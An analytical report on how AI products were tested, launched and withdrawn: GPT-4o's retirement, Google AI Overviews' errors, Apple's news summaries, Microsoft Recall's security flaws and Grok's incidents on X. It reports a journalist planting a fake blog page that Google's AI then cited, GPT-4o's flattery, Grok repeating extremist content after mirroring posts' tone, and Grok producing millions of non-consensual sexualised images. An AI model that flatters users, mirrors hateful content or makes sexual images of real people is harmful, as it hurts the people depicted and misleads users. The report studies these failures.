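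*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that the 0.1% could have been about 100,000 people a day. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, and one in 20 paid, it would be 2% of paying users.

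The protest peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, so they represent a committed group more than ChatGPT users in general. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about finding an alternative.

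Moving to the API only partly solved the problem. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to publish a dated API version with that month's improvements to GPT-4o, but Wu found that the newest dated version was still the one from November 2024. OpenAI shut down the undated API model that tracked ChatGPT's version on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. After that, people could still use GPT-4o through the API, but only an earlier version than the one they were used to in ChatGPT.

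The two withdrawals differed mainly in how long people had used the version they lost. HH lasted less than a week, too short for most people to build work or a relationship around it. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months before its first removal. People adapt more to a faulty version the longer they use it, so removing it later can do more harm. Providers therefore have another reason to find faults early, even when they can switch models within a day.

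Advance notice gives people time to adapt if they depend on a version for work. It probably helps less with emotional attachment, which a few more weeks of daily conversation might deepen. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice, which was short given Altman's promise. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3. Large workplaces and universities can also turn some older models back on for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

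## AI answers in Google Search

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. People get them whether or not they want them, whereas people who got the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had chosen to talk to a chatbot. Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a year of trials.

### The trial in Search Labs

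Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* announced the trial in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience. The trial was in English and open to people in the United States who signed up through Search Labs, the company's programme for early experiments. Google also limited which types of query could produce an AI answer. It later opened the trial to American teenagers, and by November it had expanded it to more than 120 countries and territories, according to Tom's Guide's *Google is testing generative AI in its main search results*.

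In March 2024, Google began showing AI answers to some people who had not signed up. Search Engine Land's *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* reports that the test covered only some queries and a small share of American searches. This was close to a canary release, and it avoided the bias that comes from testing only on volunteers.

Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on Alphabet's *2024 Q1 Earnings Call* (2024) that the AI features had served billions of queries by 25 April. Google did not say how many people had made them. During the trial, the marketing agency Seer Interactive noted that the company had released no figure, and KQED described the testers only as a small subset of selected users. Within a week of launch, hundreds of millions of people had access, according to Google's *Generative AI in Search*.

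The product that launched also differed from the one most volunteers had tried. It ran on a new Gemini model customised for search, and it appeared much less often. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024), BrightEdge, a search-marketing company, found AI answers on 84% of the queries it tracked during the trial but on fewer than 15% after the launch. Google says it used the trial to learn where AI answers help most, so by the launch it had probably stopped showing them for many queries they handled badly.

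### Rocks, glue and missing information

A little over a week after the launch, people began posting screenshots of absurd answers. In one, Google recommended eating rocks, and in another it suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google explained what had gone wrong in a post on 30 May.

AI Overviews mostly summarise pages that Google's ranking system has found, so they make things up less often than a chatbot that relies on its training alone. But if a page is bad, even an accurate summary of it will be a bad answer. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat, a situation Google calls a data void. One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the AI Overview presented it as advice. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Forums are often good sources of first-hand experience,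 but they also contain a lot of sarcasm. In a few other cases, the model misread a page that was correct.

Before the launch, Google had used red teaming, samples of typical queries and tests on live traffic. A sample of typical queries was unlikely to include a question about eating rocks, which Google says practically nobody had asked before the screenshots spread. A red team told to ask silly questions might well have found the problem quickly. Google's explanation is weaker for the glue answer, because cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem.

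### How publicity changed the queries

Once the screenshots spread, people tried the same questions and made up new ones. Google saw nonsensical searches that seemed intended to produce errors. The trial could not have included many of these searches, because people made them in response to the launch.

Suppose ten people a year ask a particular absurd question. A trial that covers one search in a thousand would probably miss it. If ten million people then see a screenshot of the answer and 1% of them try the question, Google gets 100,000 such searches within days. Even a perfect random sample of the previous year's searches would not have predicted this. The March test had the same limitation because too few people had the feature for mocking it to become popular.

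Most of those 100,000 people would know the answer was wrong, so the publicity increased the number of failures much more than the harm. It also made the failures harder to count. Google said many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. It encouraged anyone who saw a screenshot to run the search themselves, which was sensible advice but produced more of the unusual searches.

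The web changes after a launch too, and people can change it on purpose. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first among technology journalists. A day later, Google listed him first and cited his victory. Google replied that its spam protections work in the overwhelming majority of cases and that most such examples are unrealistic searches. It had defended the rocks answer in much the same way two years earlier. No test before launch could have included Germain's page, though a red team could have planted a similar one.

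### One violation in seven million

In the May post, Google also said it had found answers that broke its content policies, such as potentially harmful or obscene ones, for fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview.

Google now handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. If 15% of them produced an AI Overview and one in 7 million of those overviews broke the rules, there would be about 290 violations a day. If every search produced an AI Overview, there would be nearly 2,000.

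At that rate, a test of a million queries would have only a 13% chance of including a violation. For a 95% chance, Google would need about 21 million queries and a reliable way to recognise the bad answer among them. The Labs trial was large enough in principle, since two billion different queries would have contained nearly 300 violations, but people could not have read all the answers to find them.

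The figure is also based on unique queries, so a bad answer counts once whether one person or a million people see it. It includes only the violations Google found, partly through feedback and outside reports. If Google found a tenth of all violations, the true rate would be one in 700,000.

The figure is also almost useless as a measure of accuracy, because an answer that gives the wrong opening date for a museum breaks no content policy. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it already showed above some results. It published no accuracy figure for either.

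### Restricting the answers instead of withdrawing them

Google kept AI Overviews and made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited its use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI answers for some kinds of queries where they had not helped. It already aimed not to show them for breaking news, and it added restrictions for health queries.

Restricting AI Overviews for some types of query was a better mitigation than Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations, because a search without an AI Overview still returns the ordinary results. Google can roll back the feature for one type of query alone, on its own servers, but working out which types to restrict is difficult.

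BrightEdge's data show that the share of queries with AI Overviews fell from 11% to under 7% during June 2024. Search Engine Land reports that the share for education queries fell from 26% to 13%. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* notes that the decline had begun in April, before the launch, so the screenshots probably explain only part of it.

### The liver tests

Google said in its 2024 post that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but it did something close to that in January 2026, after The Guardian investigated its health answers. When asked about the normal range of liver blood tests, AI Overviews had given lists of numbers with little context and hadn't accounted for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Experts warned that someone with liver disease might wrongly conclude that their results were normal and put off further care.

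Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that Google had removed the answers for two of these queries. The removal covered specific phrases, not health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the questions could still produce an AI Overview.

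Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by good websites. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing context. The answer would pass a test that checks each number against its source, but a doctor who considered what a patient would do after reading it might still reject it.

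Worried people do search for this, unlike the question about rocks. Yet the problem came to light only some 20 months after the launch, when journalists found it. Users are unlikely to report an answer that looks reasonable, and few check it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on a source in the AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

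### The Oumi analysis

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

The 91% is based on only the 1,609 Gemini 3 answers that Oumi could assess, according to Webb (2026) in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi could not assess the rest, partly because it needed to find the exact passages they cited. It could compare the two models directly on just 158 questions, where accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. That is a difference of about eight questions, and some of it could be due to chance. The share of answers that were correct but included at least one claim their sources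 did not support rose much more, from 37% to 56%.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Mistakes in the benchmark probably account for little of the error rate. Google has its own corrected version, and Webb reports that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

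The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Those questions are therefore harder than most searches. Oumi also repeated a search several times if no AI Overview appeared, so it may have graded some answers that Google's system usually withholds. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether the answers were correct, although Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand.

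Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending search queries in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport, and split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The pages didn't mention most of these, which may still have been true. The pages directly contradicted 2.7% of all claims.

The sites that AI Overviews cited were on average more credible than the other results on the first page, so poor sources may be a smaller part of the problem than in 2024. But the summaries were not always accurate, even when the sources were good. In one of the Times's examples, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's list of members, which included him.

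### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times reported that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Calculating such a figure means multiplying the number of searches by the share that produce an AI Overview and by the share of those overviews that are wrong. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. TechSpot gets 57 million errors an hour by taking a tenth of that, which assumes that every search produces an AI Overview.

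*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a lower estimate of up to 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour. This estimate assumes that half of all searches produce an AI Overview and that 9% of those are wrong.

Estimates of how often AI Overviews appear vary widely. In July 2026, the analytics companies Similarweb and Semrush found them in 43% and 48% of Google searches, respectively, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The table combines the different estimates with Oumi's 9% error rate and with an assumed error rate of 1%, in case ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA.

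| Source of the estimate | Searches with an AI Overview | Errors an hour if 9% are wrong | Errors an hour if 1% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption behind the highest figure | 100% | 51 million | 5.7 million |
| Semrush, July 2026 | 48% | 25 million | 2.7 million |
| Similarweb, July 2026 | 43% | 22 million | 2.5 million |
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 18% | 9 million | 1.0 million |
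| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million | 0.8 million |

"Tens of millions" is therefore possible, but only if AI Overviews appear on nearly half of searches and ordinary questions are about as hard as the benchmark's. A few million an hour is easier to defend. The two assumptions are connected because the type of search affects both how often AI Overviews appear and how hard the questions are. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of other queries, so the searches that produce them may be harder than average, though probably not as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

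These figures don't show whether people are better informed with AI Overviews than without them, since ordinary web pages contain errors too. Google could find out by turning the feature off for a random group of users and comparing their beliefs with other users' after both groups look up questions with known answers.

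## AI features shipped to phones and PCs: Apple's notification summaries and Microsoft Recall

Google runs AI Overviews on its own servers, so it could stop showing them for some searches without updating anyone's phone. Apple's notification summaries, which condense a stack of missed notifications from one app into a line or two, are harder to correct because the model runs on the phone. Willison (2024) describes the model as Apple's own, with 3 billion parameters, which makes it about a fortieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Pike explains in *It’s Good for Apple, and Okay for You* that the design suits Apple because it uses the company's fast chips, supports its promises about privacy, and saves it from paying for servers to summarise a billion people's notifications.

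### What changes when the model is on the device

A company that hosts a model can store conversations, grade a sample and count the errors. When the model runs on a phone, its output normally stays there. Apple gave users a way to report a bad summary, but in December 2024 the BBC noted that the company had not said how many reports it had received.

Devices also get updates at different times, because their owners have some say in when to install them. Microsoft shipped Recall, which lets people search their past activity on a PC, in an optional Windows update in April 2025. The update was due to become mandatory in May, according to Winaero's *Recall and Click to Do features are available* (2025). Microsoft also turned the feature on gradually over the same month, so two identical PCs could behave differently for weeks.

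Unless the developer has built in a remote switch, a fix has to reach devices in the same way. Counting from the day someone discovers the fault,

faulty outputs = outputs per day × fault rate × (days to publish the fix + average days to install it)

A remote switch cuts the last term to the time devices take to check for new settings. It works only on devices that can still start and go online. Many computers running CrowdStrike's software could not, so customers had to repair them by hand.

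### What Apple's beta testers saw

Gurman (2024) reported in July that Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, would miss the first release of iOS 18 in September. Apple planned to add it by October and use the extra weeks to fix bugs. Notification summaries at first covered only Mail and Messages. On 28 August, the third test version of iOS 18.1 extended them to every app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024). Summaries of news alerts therefore had about two months of beta testing, initially among developers only. MacRumors also noted that Apple's settings screen already warned that "summary accuracy may vary based on content".

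Testers noticed the errors. MacSparky's *Apple Intelligence Summarization* found that the feature occasionally got things wrong, but made allowances because it was an early beta. TechRadar's *Trust me* describes turning it off a month before the public release. *Apple Intelligence notification summaries are honestly pretty bad*, a review based on months of use, calls the feature fundamentally flawed. The summaries were so often bizarre that the reviewer regularly sent them, for fun, to the friends whose messages they garbled.

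Apple had public evidence that the model often misread short texts. A mistake in the summary of a friend's message is often funny, and the reader usually knows the friend well enough to spot it. A false news summary is harder to spot because it appears next to a news organisation's logo and the reader may have no other information about the event.

The same review reproduces one of Apple's prompts, which anyone can read in a system folder on a Mac. It limits a summary to 10 words and prohibits summarising violent or self-harm content. If Apple used a similar prompt for news, the model did not follow it in the case that caused the most trouble.

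Apple could have tested its summaries of news alerts much more thoroughly than its summaries of private messages. Headlines are public, so the company could have grouped years of them as a phone would and run them through the model on its own computers. If one group in 10,000 produced a false headline, a test of 30,000 groups would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. Checking every summary against the original headlines would have been tedious, but a second model could have picked out the likely errors for people to read.

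### From the BBC's complaint to the suspension

On 21 November 2024, an Apple notification summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The article was about the International Criminal Court's warrant for the Israeli prime minister, who had not been arrested. A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot, which the BBC could not independently verify.

Apple Intelligence launched in Britain in December. Within days, some readers saw a summary under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The Verge (2024) covered the BBC's complaint on 13 December, which is day 0 in this table.

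| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 December 2024 | News of the BBC's complaint | 0 |
| 3 January 2025 | A summary names Luke Littler as world darts champion hours before the final | 21 |
| 6 January | Apple responds publicly for the first time | 24 |
| 16 January | Apple suspends news summaries in a test version of iOS 18.3 | 34 |
| 27 January | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to everyone | 45 |

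By 19 December, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders had urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple at first planned to update the feature "rather than pause" it, as MyJoyOnline put it. LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* reports that Apple promised an update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer which text was a summary, and noted that the summaries were optional. With a clearer label, readers would have known that a model wrote the text, but not whether it was true.

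Apple announced the suspension ten days later, on 16 January, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* reports that Apple turned off summaries for the whole News & Entertainment category, which also included YouTube, Disney+ and GarageBand, Apple's music-making app. The ordinary notifications still arrived, so people lost very little. For other apps, Apple put summaries in italics, added warnings about mistakes, and let users turn off an app's summaries from the notification itself, according to Android Authority.

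On 16 January, only people running the test version got these changes. Everyone else had to wait for the finished update and install it, or find the setting and turn the summaries off. The finished update also turned Apple Intelligence on by default on supported devices, so more people probably began getting summaries of their messages and email.

As an invented example, suppose iPhones produced 100 million news summaries a day and one in 10,000 was badly false. That would be 10,000 false headlines a day, or 450,000 in the 45 days before Apple published the fix. An average installation delay of two weeks would add 140,000, bringing the total to 590,000. If Apple had turned the summaries off remotely on 16 January, after the 34 days it took to decide, the total would have been 340,000, or about two-fifths lower.

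Outsiders publicised only a handful of errors, including some in summaries of Sky News and Washington Post alerts. Many readers spotted the best-known ones at once because they were about famous people. An error in a summary about a local planning dispute would probably have gone unnoticed.

### How news summaries returned

News summaries came back in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, and users could choose which categories of app to include, AppleInsider reports. They reached the public in September, eight months after the suspension. Anyone who turns them on for news sees a warning outlined in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify information" (Gadget Hacks). Each news summary is labelled as written by Apple Intelligence, and a prompt after updating lets users keep the summaries or turn them off, according to 9to5Mac.

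Apple would not tell Ars Technica what it had changed in the model. Ars Technica's *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer* concludes that the fix is to warn people to expect errors and let them turn the feature off. The warning is honest, but readers who heed it have to open every article, which removes most of the reason for a summary.

heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still found strange news summaries in the test version. A month after the public release, a writer at 9to5Mac thought the summaries were better and had seen no reports of serious errors, although many more people now owned a phone that could produce them. That is encouraging but weak evidence. People who turned the feature on after reading a red warning are less likely to be shocked by a mistake, and nobody reports the mistakes they don't notice.

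Outsiders can measure some faults because everyone with a suitable device has a copy of the model. The non-profit AI Forensics tested Apple's model through the tools Apple gives app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, invented one in 6% of cases. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white and over 80% of the time when the character was Hispanic or Asian.

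AI Forensics deliberately made the social situations ambiguous, so 15% is not the error rate for ordinary notifications. But Gemma's lower score shows that having to fit the model onto a phone doesn't fully explain the fault.

### Recall before its release date

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, together with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with chips for running AI models. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds. Models on the PC analyse the images so the user can later search for almost anything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft planned to release a preview on all Copilot+ PCs on 18 June.

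In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont describes how he got Recall running on a machine without the special chip. He found that Recall stored the text from the screen in an ordinary database file in the user's folder, and that another account on the same PC could read the file. Recall did not filter out financial information, and it kept messages that the user had deleted from the original app. It was on by default, although Microsoft called it optional.

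Microsoft had said the Recall data was encrypted. The encryption protected the data if someone stole the laptop, but Windows decrypts files for a logged-in user, and malware running on the PC can then read them too. Beaumont tested this on his own machine with a common data-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data. Several days of history took up only about 90 kilobytes. Beaumont withheld the technical details until the release to give Microsoft time to act.

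On 7 June, Microsoft promised to make Recall opt-in and to encrypt the search database. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it moved Recall to the Windows Insider Program, in which volunteers test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) contains both announcements.

### What changed during the delay

Microsoft changed Recall's default setting before it changed the release channel. The channel change gave it time for a much deeper redesign, which Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes.

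| Feature | Plan in May 2024 | Plan on 7 June | Insider preview in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving images of the screen | On by default | Off by default | Off by default, and Recall is absent by default from PCs that an employer or school manages |
| Text database | Plain text | Encrypted | Encrypted, with searches inside an isolated area of memory |
| Opening the history | No extra identity check | Windows Hello check | Windows Hello check that expires after a time |
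| Card numbers | Saved | No change announced | Filter on by default |

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. An isolated area of memory, called an enclave, keeps out even administrators and the Windows kernel. Users could now remove Recall entirely. Microsoft's attack team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

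The preview began on 22 November for Insiders whose PCs had Snapdragon chips, and on 6 December for those with AMD or Intel chips. Microsoft invited security researchers to report flaws through its bug bounty programme. Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) lists the known faults, including one that could make Recall save an excluded website if it was open in split screen. Ten days into the preview, Microsoft added to the list a fault that stopped Recall from saving anything if the user had previously installed a particular Windows update. Such conflicts are hard to find in a laboratory because it is hard to reproduce the many different histories of volunteers' PCs.

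The preview was less useful for checking the filter. Microsoft can't see or decrypt people's saved images, so it had to ask Insiders to report sensitive information that got through. A user would have to find their own card number in the history to know that the filter had missed it.

Recall became generally available on 25 April 2025, 311 days after the original date. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) says Recall would reach consumers gradually over the next month and the European Economic Area later in the year.

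The dispute continued after the redesign. PC Gamer reports that Alexander Hagenah, who had written a tool to extract data from the original Recall, produced another for the new version. Voss dates it to March 2026 and says it reads a program called AIXHost.exe. Microsoft replied in April that this was "not a bypass". That is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the design always had to release data from the enclave when the user asked to see it. But Microsoft had also said the design would restrict malware that waits for the user to sign in and then steals data, and Hagenah's tool casts doubt on how well it does so.

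### Why outsiders found Recall's fault first

Beaumont needed only one computer to show that Recall was unsafe, because the database was readable every time. Apple's model got some summaries right and others wrong, so one tester could show that it made mistakes but not how often users would see a false headline. Early access to software is therefore much better for finding a design flaw than for measuring a rare error.

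Apple's testers found errors before the release. Apple could treat these errors as normal for a beta, and its settings already warned about accuracy. Microsoft had more trouble treating Beaumont's findings about Recall that way, because they contradicted its public statements about security. Microsoft's chief executive had also just told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

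Microsoft deserves only part of the credit for the early discovery. It had planned to skip the Insider stage, and Beaumont examined the software on hardware it wasn't designed for. But Microsoft announced the software publicly four weeks before the release, which gave Beaumont a reason to examine it and left Microsoft time to change its plans.

Delaying Recall was expensive for Microsoft, but fixing it after release would have been much worse for customers. If the original version had shipped on 18 June, a later update could have encrypted or deleted the databases on PCs that installed it, but Microsoft could not have recovered any copies that thieves had already taken.

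## A chatbot inside a social network: Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, the social network that Musk also owns, people can tag @grok under a post to ask it something, and it replies in public. A bad answer can therefore reach everyone reading the thread, whereas a bad notification summary usually reaches one phone owner. X has used Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

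The number of people who see a fault therefore depends on the audience as well as on the number of answers:

views of faulty answers = answers × fault rate × average readers per answer

A thousand bad answers from a private chatbot reach about a thousand people. If each answer is instead a public post with 200 readers, the answers get 200,000 views, and any reader can save a copy that neither xAI nor X controls.

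Users can also use Grok on someone who has never used it. A canary release gives little protection against this, because it limits how many people can use a feature but not whom they can use it on. Someone in a 1% canary could ask Grok to alter a photo of anyone. The person in the photo may not be in either group of an A/B test, so the test would not record the harm. If the company judged the feature by how much people used it, abuse would raise the score, as flattery did for GPT-4o.

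One advantage of public answers is that outsiders can collect and count them, which they could not do with ChatGPT's private conversations.

### Old instructions in July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories on X.

xAI blamed a change to the code around the model, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. These told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, as Dataconomy reports. When the post was extremist, Grok's reply could be extremist too.

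xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the public bot after the code had been live for 16 hours. People could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The public account returned on Saturday 12 July, after xAI had removed the old code and rebuilt the system. The company also published the new system prompt.

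xAI's first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, said that X's millions of users helped it find and correct faults quickly. xAI was also deleting posts and had started to block hate speech before Grok published it. A working filter of that kind would have been more useful on 7 July.

Testing the model alone would not have caught this fault, because a benchmark would not have included the old instructions or a thread full of extremist posts. If xAI's account is right, the model would have scored about the same on 6 July as on 8 July. To find the fault, the company would have had to run the whole bot, with the new code, on the kind of threads people tag it in.

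A short canary release would probably have worked too. As an invented example, suppose @grok wrote 50,000 replies an hour and the new code made one in 500 antisemitic. A full release would produce 1,600 antisemitic replies in 16 hours. A canary release handling 1% of replies would write 1,500 in three hours. About three of those would be antisemitic on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A person or a second model would still have to read the replies.

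Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on 12 July, when he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both explanations may be partly right. The code change explains why the behaviour started that night, while the model's training may explain why an instruction to match the tone of a post led to praise for Hitler. In that case, xAI could have found the weakness earlier by testing the model with many system prompts, including bad ones, but it still would not have known that a bad one was about to go live.

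xAI had already had a warning. After an update on 14 May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. In Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what checks xAI had introduced, and whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of trouble. A check on who can edit a prompt would probably not have stopped the July change, which xAI described as an ordinary update with an unexpected effect.

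### Altered photos of real people

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter real photos, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, an Independent article republished by Newswav. Users told Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence reported in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

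The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The group estimated that 23,000 of these showed children, or one every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

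Because the sample is large, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for images that the AI or the researchers misclassified. The group also did not check whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some adults may have asked for edits of their own photos.

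The New York Times' figure is lower partly because it covers only women and fewer days. Peryton's count is harder to reconcile with the others, because three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, more than the requests Peryton counted on the busiest day. Peryton may have counted a narrower kind of request, or one request may have produced several images.

By any of these figures, the fault was far too common for a test to miss by chance. A tester with one photo and one obvious request would probably have found it within minutes. Either nobody at xAI or X tried this before launch, or the companies knew about the fault and released the feature anyway.

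Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the company removed the safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed and edginess. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Restrictions by payment and place

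X responded in stages, and each restriction left some way to keep making the images.

| Restriction in January 2026 | What people could still do |
| --- | --- |
| From 9 January, only paying users could edit images on X | Subscribers could make the same edits as before |
| From 14 January, X added technical limits on edits that undress real people | The separate Grok app reportedly still produced them |
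| X blocked the feature in places where such edits are illegal | People elsewhere could edit photos of someone who lived in one of those places |

Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could misuse it, and payment records might help police identify those who did. But a subscription fee doesn't protect the person in the photo. Blocking the feature by location has a similar weakness because it depends on where the user is, and the person in the photo may live in another country.

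X could have turned the photo feature off completely until the safeguards were ready, since the network had worked without it until 29 December. When Grok posted antisemitic replies in July, xAI disabled the whole public bot within 16 hours, but this time it took 16 days to add the technical limits. The antisemitic replies had been an accident, whereas the photo feature was doing what its users asked. At the average rate in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images.

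At the start of January, X's Safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users who ask for illegal images deserve much of the blame, but X could punish them only after Grok had made and posted the image, so the threat protected people only if it deterred users. The volume of requests on 2 January suggests that it deterred few.

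### Why the images remain

When OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users returned to an older version that flattered them less. Turning off an image feature stops new images but leaves the existing ones online. X can delete the posts that Grok made, but people may have saved the images, sent them privately or uploaded them to other sites. A person shown in the images may have to find and report each copy, even if they have never used X.

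Services can find some copies automatically by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known illegal images. Someone must have identified the image first, and Grok made millions of new ones. Edited copies may also need a more tolerant method than exact matching. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

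Removing posts quickly would not have been enough in July 2025 either. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). The faulty code was live for 16 hours, so an average review under that promise could take longer than the whole incident.

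### Which launches require an assessment

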